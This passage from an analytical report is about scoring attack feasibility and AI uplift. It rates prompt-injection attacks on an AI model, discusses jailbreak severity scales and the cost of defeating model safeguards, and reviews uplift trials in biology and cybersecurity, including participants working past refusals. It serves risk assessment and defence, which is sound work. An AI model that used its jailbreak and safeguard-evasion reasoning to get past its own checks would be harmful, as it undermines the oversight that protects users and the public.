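| User interaction | None | A frequent action, such as asking about meetings | An infrequent action | Extensive, such as entering personal details |

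The average of the six scores gives the likelihood of the attack.

| Average | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Very unlikely |
| 0.6 to below 1.2 | Unlikely |
| 1.2 to below 1.8 | Moderately likely |
| 1.8 to below 2.4 | Likely |
| 2.4 to 3.0 | Very likely |

For almost all of the attacks, a computing graduate (2) with a laptop (3) could strike at any time (3), knowing only the user's email address (2). Preparation would take less than a day (3), and the user would only have to ask the assistant something routine (2). In the order of the table, the average is

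(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15 / 6 = 2.5,

which is very likely. The exception is phishing, where the user also has to hand over personal details. It scores 0 for user interaction, so its average is 2.17, or likely.

Nassi and colleagues then combined likelihood with impact in a risk matrix. They rated the risk of four of their 14 threats as critical, two as very high and four as high. These ten are 71 per cent of the list, although the paper says 73 per cent. Since 13 of the 14 threats have the same likelihood, the differences in risk come almost entirely from impact.

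The scores for these attacks have better support than most ratings because Nassi and colleagues carried out most of the attacks on their own accounts. They did not show that anyone else would attempt them, so "likelihood" here means how easy an attack is, as "attack probability" did in the EVITA project.

Window of opportunity is redefined here as how often an attacker gets a chance, rather than how much access the attack needs. The added user interaction factor resembles the one in CVSS.

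With equal weights, five easy factors can also outweigh one that is nearly prohibitive. Suppose an attack needs a tool that only a few threat actors own (scored 0) but is as easy as possible on the other five factors. It also scores 15 points and averages 2.5, so the method rates it very likely, the same as an attack that any computing graduate could mount from a laptop.

Nassi and colleagues also rated the attacks again on the assumption that the assistant had a set of defences they recommend, such as asking the user to confirm risky actions. They judged that an attacker would then need a cluster of GPUs (1), advanced AI expertise (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and several months (0). The window of opportunity (3) and user interaction (2) would stay the same. The new average is

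(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7 / 6 = 1.17,

just inside the band for unlikely. The highest remaining risk is medium. If the attacker could prepare in under a month, one more point would raise the average to 1.33, or moderately likely, and the six most serious threats would go from medium to high risk.

The second set of scores is a reasoned guess, because nobody attacked an assistant with these defences in place. All five classes of threat get the same six scores, although the paper matches one class with a single defence and others with five. Breier and Hou's rule for cars would give no credit for untested protection of this kind. After Nassi and colleagues disclosed the attacks, Google deployed its own defences, including user confirmations and classifiers meant to detect hidden instructions, and it reports extensive internal testing.

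The original car scale would make the defences look stronger than Nassi and colleagues' scale does. On the car scale, the undefended attack scores at most 6 points, for a proficient attacker with restricted information, and is rated high feasibility. The defended attack scores at least 34: 17 for several months, 7 for confidential information, 6 for an expert and 4 for specialised equipment. Its feasibility is therefore rated very low, the lowest rating, which starts at 25 points. Nassi and colleagues' scale puts the same attack in the second-lowest of five bands.

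### Rating a way past the safeguards

A jailbreak is a technique for getting an AI model past its safeguards. In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak led to restrictions on an AI model. According to CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic cut off public access altogether because, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic described the problem as a potential jailbreak of narrow scope, but there was no common severity scale to settle the disagreement.

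After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, limited to cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies working on it. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and an assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, or in other words the uplift.
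- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use.

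Only discoverability and ease of weaponization concern the attacker's effort. Discoverability roughly corresponds to identification in the smartcard method, and ease of weaponization to exploitation. Together they only partly cover the five Common Criteria factors.

| Common Criteria factor | Place in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | No separate scale, but a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0 for discoverability |
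| Specialist expertise | Kept as skill with language models; expertise in cybersecurity counts towards capability gain |
| Knowledge of the target | Replaced by whether the jailbreak technique is public or confidential |
| Window of opportunity | Dropped |
| Equipment | Dropped as a cost to the attacker; existing tools set the baseline for capability gain |

Rating the two kinds of expertise separately is useful because a person may be skilled at manipulating chatbots and know nothing about breaking into networks, or the reverse. Adding all four axes together is less useful for measuring effort, because a jailbreak that provides a lot of help but is hard to find can receive the same level as a public one that provides less.

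Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. The same result today would be CJS-0, since every scanner detects the flaw. Public tools lower both the attack potential and the jailbreak severity, but the two changes mean opposite things for a defender. The lower attack potential is bad for anyone still running the old software, because the flaw is easier to exploit. The jailbreak is less severe because the model no longer adds anything.

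The total sets the minimum severity level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if a developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon or if combining it with another makes it more dangerous, but they may not lower it. Any errors of judgement at this stage will therefore overstate severity. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, though it calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit".

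Other developers may settle on a different version. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures the strength of a model's safeguards by how much money it takes to defeat them. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. A ratio between two costs has a clear meaning, unlike a ratio between two point totals. An attacker who can choose between models may pick the one whose safeguards are cheapest to defeat, just as the easiest path into a car sets its feasibility rating. Strengthening the safeguards on the best-protected model would then do little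 to stop that attacker, unless the cheaper model is also less useful for the task. Some expert risk models accordingly weigh the effort of getting past safeguards against the time a model saves.

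## Rating the same harmful task with and without an AI model

An assessor can express an AI model's uplift in attack potential points by subtracting a harmful task's score with the model from its score without it. The result is the difference score. As in Common Criteria, each score should be the lowest total over all the paths open to the attacker:

D = min A(W) − min A(W ∪ M).

A is the attack potential of a path, W is the set of paths that do not use the model, and M is the set of paths that do.

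The difference score cannot be negative, because an attacker who has the model can ignore it. If the easiest path without the model scores 14, and the model's advice leads to a path that scores 17, the lowest total with the model available is still 14. The difference score is then 0, not −3. The score assumes an attacker who picks the easiest path, but real people may do worse with a model because they trust bad advice, so a trial can find a negative effect on its average participant.

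It also assumes that the target stays the same. If a manufacturer uses the model to find and fix the easiest way in, attacks on the product may become harder after the model's release, and the assessor then has a new target to rate.

A model can make one attack path much easier and still get a low difference score. Suppose it lowers the rating of a technical attack from 20 points to 8, but the attacker could already reach the same goal by another path rated 12. The difference score is 12 − 8 = 4. If the other path were rated 8 or lower, the score would be zero.

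The assessor also has to decide which tools count as available "without the model". CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been catching up with the best closed ones. Suppose an attack scores 20 without any AI, 11 with a free model and 8 with a new commercial one. Measured against the free model, the new model's difference score is only 3, although AI as a whole has lowered the rating by 12 points. An assessor who compares each release only with the one before could approve a long series of small reductions without ever measuring their total.

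### The closest published comparisons

No published work appears to apply this subtraction to a general-purpose AI model. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* comes closest, but it uses a much simpler kind of model. In the paper, an attacker pushes a car out of its lane by falsifying the position readings its lane-keeping system receives. One version of the attack relies on the manufacturer's design data, and the other fits a statistical forecasting model to messages recorded from the car's internal network.

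| Factor | With design data | With the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month: 4 | Up to one week: 1 |
| Specialist expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 21 | 8 |

Knowledge accounts for 7 of the 13 points saved, and time and expertise account for 3 each. The levels are judgements, but a simulation supports the claim that both versions have the same effect. Each moved the car 1.25 metres from its intended position, and 0.9 metres was enough to leave the lane. No detector raised an alarm on more than 2.4 per cent of the samples.

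The 13-point difference depends on the assessor requiring the attack to go undetected. Flooding the network or sending random values also forces the car out of its lane, and each of these attacks scores only 1 point, but the detectors flag them. If the task is only to make the car leave its lane, the easiest attack scores 1 point with or without the fitted model, so the difference score is 0.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "cost differential score" for AI models. The Google DeepMind team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, which they compare to the basket of goods used to measure inflation. For each kind, the team identifies the stages that have traditionally taken attackers the most resources, then tests how far a model reduces the resources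 needed. Their suggested measurements are completion time compared with a human or ordinary software, success rate, the skill a user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets. None of these corresponds to access or special equipment, which are the last two of the five factors to change in most physical attacks.

*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) rates how hard it is to use AI in each of four steps of an attack. A step scores 0 if a suitable AI tool exists, 1 if the attacker would have to train one on existing data, 2 if software could generate the training data, and 3 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the four. The paper does not rate the same attack without AI, so a low score does not imply that AI makes the attack easier. Its example is a login page that passes whatever a visitor types to its database, a flaw with a published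 exploit. The flaw scores 0, but an attacker could easily exploit it by hand.

### Two worked cases

The following cases are illustrations, and their durations are invented. In case A, the attacker can work on the target without restriction. In case B, the attacker needs difficult access and bespoke equipment. The points for each factor come from Common Criteria.

| | A without | A with | B without | B with |
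|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months: 10 | One week: 1 | One month: 4 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Bespoke: 7 | Bespoke: 7 |
| Common Criteria total | 20 | 8 | 27 | 21 |
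| ISO/SAE 21434 total | 27 | 8 | 27 | 21 |

In case A, the difference score is 12 under Common Criteria. The attack potential required drops from High to Basic, so a product that would have met AVA_VAN.4 now fails every level. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the difference score is 19 and the feasibility rises from very low to high. The extra 7 points come entirely from the score for three months, which is 17 under ISO/SAE 21434 and 10 under Common Criteria.

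In case B, the difference score is 6 on both scales, and 17 of the remaining 21 points come from access and equipment. The attack potential rating drops from Beyond High to High under Common Criteria, and the feasibility rating rises from very low to low. *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which AI lowers the expertise an attack requires, but attackers still need to get access to the target, check results and exercise judgement. Attacks on industrial equipment also require knowledge of the particular site.

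However, an AI model can sometimes make access easier. Mehra and colleagues report that an employee of a multinational company transferred 25.6 million US dollars after a video conference with AI-generated fakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. If similar deception lowered the access rating from difficult to moderate, the total in case B would fall to 15 and the difference score would double to 12.

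Subtraction cancels some errors. If the assessor in case B wrongly rates the bespoke machine as specialised, both totals drop by 3, to 24 and 18, and the difference score remains 6. An error cancels only if the model doesn't affect the misrated factor and the same paths remain the easiest. Errors in time and expertise, the factors a model is most likely to change, do not cancel.

### What the time scale and the bands conceal

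If a model cuts a task from 20 hours to ten minutes, the attacker works 120 times as fast, but the difference score is zero because all times under a day get the same points. Cutting 24 months to seven months also scores zero, since everything beyond six months gets 19 points. The next table shows what happens when a model halves the time and changes nothing else.

| Time saved | Common Criteria | ISO/SAE 21434 |
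|---|---|---|
| 24 months to 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months to 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months to 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 months to 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 months to 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 weeks to 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 hours to 10 | 0 | 0 |

A model that doubled an attacker's speed on everything could therefore appear useless or very dangerous, depending on which task the assessor chose.

Finer time levels solve part of the problem. The smartcard method has a separate level for less than an hour, so cutting both identification and exploitation from 20 hours to ten minutes would lower the rating by 4 points. The drop from 24 months to seven would still not change it. Reporting the estimated times themselves, with a range for each, would be better. Readers could then see both the ratio and the amount saved, which matter for different reasons. Saving 17 months may make a criminal group willing to attempt an attack, while saving 20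 hours matters mainly to someone who wants to repeat it.

The starting total also limits the score, because an attack that starts at 3 points cannot lose more than 3. Some attacks are impossible without a model and have no starting total. In Common Criteria's example of a key that changes every week, an attack that takes two weeks is impossible. If a model cuts the time to three days, the attack becomes possible, but there is no total to subtract from. The assessor should report such a case separately, because any number would understate it.

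Converting the totals to bands adds more distortion. Under Common Criteria, a drop from 19 to 14 leaves an attack in the Moderate band, while a drop from 20 to 19 moves it to a lower one. A drop from 45 to 25 does not change the band on either scale. An assessor should therefore report both totals and the difference, and use a band only where a decision depends on it, such as whether a product passes.

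### More attackers and more attempts

The difference score rates one attack by one attacker or team, so it doesn't measure how many more people could carry out the attack. Reducing the required skill from expert to proficient counts for 3 points, whether there are ten proficient people for every expert or ten thousand. CERT-EU considers this wider access perhaps the most consequential change. It cites FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical skill that used AI to write much of its software and briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware group. One group is weak evidence, and nobody knows what FunkSec would have managed without AI, but if AI enabled a thousand such groups, a score for a single attack would leave out most of the harm.

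Repeated attempts count only in part. CERT-EU points out that an AI agent which usually fails can still find more flaws than a human expert if it tries thousands of approaches an hour. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

Repeated attempts by a single model may not be independent, since the model can fail every time for the same reason. When repetition works against one target, the attack takes less time and the attack potential score can fall. If the attacker runs the same agent against 200 companies in the same week, the attack potential of each attack is unchanged.

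It is better to report scale separately than to add points for it, which would combine the effort of one attack with the number of attacks. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) separately considers speed, cost, the scale of attacks and the number of people who could carry them out. In its example from early 2025, models made attackers modestly faster but did not greatly increase the scale of attacks. They also did little to increase the number of potential attackers, because using the models' help took technical knowledge. The results may differ for today's models, but it is still useful to report these factors separately.

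### Where to count the model

An assessor could treat an AI model as equipment, as an expert who joins the team, or as published knowledge. The way Common Criteria treats freely distributed attack tools suggests counting the model as equipment and rating expertise by the skill the human still needs. Counting the model as an expert would hide the uplift, because the attack would still score 6 points for expertise.

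A public chatbot would be standard equipment, worth 0 points. An attack agent that someone had to build around it might be specialised. A model released only to selected organisations would be bespoke, because its distribution is controlled. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, according to CERT-EU. If the attacker in case A needed a model restricted like this, equipment would score 7 instead of 4, the total would be 11, and the difference score would fall from 12 to 9. It would return to 12 once an equally capable model became public.

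The rating should also include the effort of getting past the model's safeguards. If the attacker in case A first spent two weeks on a jailbreak, the work would take three weeks and score 4 for time, for a total of 11. If the jailbreak also required an expert in manipulating language models, the total would be 14.

Knowledge of the target should change only if the model replaces information about the specific product. A clear explanation of how encryption works lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but it doesn't change the knowledge score, because the required knowledge of the target was already public. A model that reconstructs a confidential design from the software on the device would lower the knowledge score from 7 to 0, as the statistical model did for the lane-keeping attack. The assessor should then include the time the reconstruction takes. In slides on rating software attacks,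 O'Donoghue also raises the possibility of counting reverse engineering as time instead of as knowledge of the target, and notes that this departs somewhat from Common Criteria.

The same help from a model can legitimately change several factors, but an assessor double counts by subtracting points for each kind of help instead of rating a complete attack. In case A, an expert with the model might need one day, which gives 0 + 6 + 4 = 10 points. A proficient attacker with the model needs a week, which gives 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Combining the expert's time with the proficient attacker's skill would give 0 + 3 + 4 = 7, but neither of them can carry out an attack with that rating. Each total should be for an attack that one attacker or team could carry out from beginning to end.

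### Whether the model replaces published instructions

An AI model could blur the smartcard method's distinction between identification and exploitation by giving its user instructions that would otherwise have come from an earlier attacker.

The difference score depends on which attacker the assessor rates. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the electromagnetic pulse attack on a car's chip scored 27 points for the first attacker and 11 for a follower with instructions, when both owned the car. If a model could give the first attacker everything in those instructions, it would remove 16 points. But Breier and Hou advise analysts to rate the follower from the start. An analyst who does so has already assumed that the instructions exist, so the difference score is zero.

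A model may also provide only part of the instructions. Breier and Hou note that an attacker has to search for the right pulse position and timing again on each new target. A model could suggest where to start, but someone would still have to experiment on the chip.

For this reason, the assessor should calculate separate difference scores for identification and exploitation. If a model only finds and explains a procedure that is already public, it may save the follower some time but doesn't help with discovery. If it discovers a new attack, identification becomes easier, and the discoverer can share the result with people who have no access to the model, so withdrawing the model afterwards would not restore the original score.

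Security updates also make flaws easier to discover. Even if the manufacturer publishes no details, an attacker can compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Italian certification officials warn in ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) that attackers can now make this comparison with AI in minutes.

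### Comparing factors without adding them

Many of these faults arise when an assessor converts the factors to points and adds them. The assessor can instead list the levels of the five factors with and without the model side by side, then apply Breier and Hou's dominance test. This test checks whether the path with the model needs less of at least one factor and no more of any other.

Both worked cases pass the test. The attacker needs less time and less skill, and nothing else changes. Unlike a difference score of 12 or 6, the list also shows which obstacles remain for the attacker. In case A, the remaining obstacle is one piece of specialised equipment. In case B, a defender can still rely on guarding the target and controlling the supply of a rare machine.

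The test is inconclusive when a model lowers one requirement and raises another. For example, an attack might take an expert one month without a model and a layman two months with one, with both using public information, standard equipment and unlimited access. Common Criteria gives the expert's path 10 points and the layman's 7, for a difference score of 3. ISO/SAE 21434 gives the same paths 10 and 17 points, so the expert's path is still the easier one and the difference score is 0. Stating that laymen can now carry out the attack, though more slowly than an expert, tells readers more than either score and lets them judge how much the change matters.

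An assessor who needs a number to rank hundreds of tasks can still use the points for a first sorting, provided they keep the levels, try more than one time scale, and do not treat a score of 12 as twice the uplift of a score of 6.

### How certifiers are responding

Certification bodies face the same problem from the defender's side, because AI may lower the effort needed to attack products they have already approved. This was a recurring topic in the programme of ICCC (2026), the International Common Criteria Conference, held in Rome from 28 September to 1 October. A vice president of Cisco gave a keynote on modernising Common Criteria in the age of AI. The *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation* panel included an Italian certification official, speakers from an evaluation laboratory and Qualcomm, and the editor of the planned deep learning standard. The panel's abstract lists the calculation of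 attack potential among the practices that AI is reshaping, but proposes no new rating points.

The officials who spoke about AI did not call for a new system. In ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), an officer of Italy's cybersecurity agency argues that roles and processes should evolve rather than be replaced. The Italian talk on updates raises a more serious concern, that manufacturers are using AI to build products too complex for human evaluators to understand with the resources of a normal evaluation. If so, laboratories may miss easy attacks and score products too highly, even before attackers use AI.

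Laboratories could use AI as well, but Common Criteria requires reproducible results. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026), a talk from the German laboratory TÜViT, gives this requirement as a reason to examine critically where the tools help. Some developers are more constrained, because site security rules effectively forbid advanced AI tools where engineers handle the most closely guarded design information, according to ICCC's *Evolving CC for the AI Era* (2026). The rules keep secrets from leaking, but they prevent these engineers from checking a design with tools that an attacker can use on the finished product.

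CERT-EU, writing as a defender of networks, cites Google's estimate that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days in the 2026 report, so exploitation now tends to start before a fix exists. The average can hide wide variation, and it does not show how much of the change is due to AI. Still, organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install updates. CERT-EU advises them to expose fewer systems to the internet, fix critical flaws within days and limit what an intruder can reach. It also built a team of AI agents from publicly available models, and the agents consistently found exploitable flaws in real applications.

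AI could also raise the standard that manufacturers have to meet. Hans de Vries, ENISA's chief cybersecurity and operational officer, said in May 2026 that companies no longer have an excuse for not knowing about flaws in their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (2026). CERT-EU is more cautious about the burden on defenders, who have to check each reported flaw and test each fix, while an attacker needs only one working exploit.

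### Certificates already issued

A certificate can remain valid long after the assumptions behind its attack ratings stop holding. sec-certs, a website that collects certification records, lists a French certificate for a smartcard product valid from February 2026 to February 2031. In case A, a product could have earned AVA_VAN.4 because its easiest attack scored 20. If a model then lowered that score to 8, the product would fail a new evaluation at every level, but its existing certificate would not change. Even in case B, where most of the protection is physical, a product that had met AVA_VAN.5 would meet only AVA_VAN.4.

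Fixing the product is also difficult because the certificate applies to the version the laboratory examined. Customers remain exposed if the manufacturer waits for approval before releasing an update, but releasing it immediately changes the certified product and may reveal the flaw. The conference programme included a talk from the chipmaker NXP on moving from "certify before patching" to managing risk over a product's life, and another on how Canada monitors products after certification. ENISA publishes guidelines for the EU scheme on handling vulnerabilities and on major and minor changes to certified products.

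Authorities can revise the rating guidance without waiting for a new standard. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) was updated in December 2025. A fourth edition of ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation methodology, followed in May 2026, but the January 2025 text of the EU's certification rules (EUR-Lex, 2025) names the 2022 edition. Changing the points would not settle what to do about existing certificates. If an authority raised the points for a week's work so that old products still passed, those products would keep their certificates without being any harder to attack.

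A certification body could start with the evaluation reports it already has. Common Criteria has evaluators record their estimates and the reasons for them, so the body could lower the scores for time and expertise and recalculate the totals without repeating the laboratory work. With both factors at zero, the attack in case A would score only 4 points and the attack in case B would score 17, so products like the one in case A should come first. This check would cover only the attacks the laboratory thought of. To find a new, easier attack, somebody would have to test the product again, preferably with the same AI tools that attackers have.

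## What trials and capability tests can supply for each factor

An assessor who rates a task with and without an AI model has to choose ten levels, one for each of the five factors in each case. Experiments can replace some of those judgements with measurements, but seldom in the form a rating requires. A rating depends on the least effort with which an attack succeeds, whereas researchers running a trial usually fix the effort, for example at eight weeks of a beginner's time, and count how many people succeed.

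That count gives one point on R(e), the curve Littlewood and colleagues proposed for the probability that a system withstands effort e. To find how much time or skill makes success likely, researchers would have to vary both. So far they have mostly compared people who have a model with people who don't, and kept everything else the same.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants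 had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks without guidance. Together the tasks resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five people without them (6.6 per cent) achieved. In Littlewood and colleagues' terms, the probability that the tasks would withstand eight weeks of a beginner's effort was 0.948 with a model and 0.934 without one. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much rarer or more than twice as common.

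The trial was inconclusive because so few people finished. Its designers had assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The forecasters and biologists whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* were also too optimistic, at 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

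Other results favour the models slightly. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

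The trial has usable data on elapsed time. The model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. But on the rating scales, six days can be worth anything from 0 to 13 points, depending on whether they cross a boundary such as one month.

The trial provides much less evidence about expertise, because every participant was a beginner. Measuring how much skill a model replaces would also require a group of trained biologists working without a model. Access and equipment were the same for both groups, who worked in the same fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or set anything up. Hong and colleagues also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the results do not include the effort of getting past them.

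A low success rate might mean that the advice was bad, or that laboratory work requires manual skill that written advice can't supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out which. One task began with picking the right pieces of DNA from a list, which required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but many of them had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 used the right pieces with a method that could work, and 12 people succeeded.

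The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), compared with the 21 per cent (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Some people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. But bad advice explains part of the result, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today could find a larger effect.

### Beginners answering questions

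Effects have been much larger where beginners only had to work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology tests. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Assignment to the two conditions was only partly random. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between them, while 47 people with programming experience each worked in one.

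This study comes closest to measuring the expertise factor, because experts without models had answered four of the same test sets. Beginners with models beat them on three. For written questions, that supports lowering the required expertise from expert to layman, a difference of 6 points. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some of the apparent gain in skill may come from the extra time.

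Nearly 90 per cent of participants said safeguards gave them little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the models' best results.

Scores on written tests are a poor guide to laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A few months later, participants in the laboratory trial had access to o3, and 73 of the 77 failed to complete the core tasks.

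### Beginners attacking computers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a cybersecurity trial of similar size. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 participants three simulated attacks to carry out between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

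Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with a model and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Few of these differences were statistically significant. The speed comparison also includes only people who finished, so if a model helps slower people finish at all, their times lower the model group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

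Aguirre and colleagues separated participants by skill, so their design could yield a score for expertise. An assessor would need to compare novices who had a model with technical participants who did not. If the two groups succeeded equally often in the same time, the model would have made up for the difference in skill.

Their trial also included safeguards, unlike the laboratory trial. Half the participants with models had a request refused, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The measured speeds therefore already reflect some of the effort of getting past the safeguards.

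The results were out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs by itself, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled programs. Human participants had spent up to eight hours on these challenges, and almost all had failed the harder ones.

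Both times are under a day, so the time scale would not show the speedup. For a task like this, the change appears almost entirely under expertise, where the requirement drops to being able to install the agent and type a request.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had left on the target, which saved time and money. Testers have to reset the target between runs, or the later runs will understate the time and money an attack takes.

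*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a large competition in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. The best teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The agents were not assigned at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways. But if the pattern is real, a model can save an expert a lot of time without allowing a layman to take the expert's place.

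### Models working alone

Capability tests need no human participants, so they are quicker and cheaper than trials. Some express task difficulty in terms that match the factors. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades cybersecurity tasks by the experience they typically require. In 2023 models could complete tasks for apprentices with less than a year of experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks for experts with ten years or more. Years of experience are easier to agree on than the difference between "proficient" and "expert", though two people with ten years of experience can differ a good deal in skill.

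For elapsed time, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this time, at 80 per cent reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

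These figures can supply the time an attack takes without a model, which trials often leave unknown. An attack on The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, has 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. AISI reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. If attempts are independent, an attacker with that model would need slightly more than three tries on average, so the rating should also include the time and cost of the failed tries.

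The security company Irregular tests models on real systems. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 per cent), and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). This shows rapid progress, but an assessor cannot convert it into attack potential points without knowing how much time and skill the 52 additional challenges demand of a person.

### How to score a $168 attack

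AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design went through threat modelling and a security review. AISI did not deliberately build in an attack path. It wanted to see whether a model could find and exploit one by itself, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

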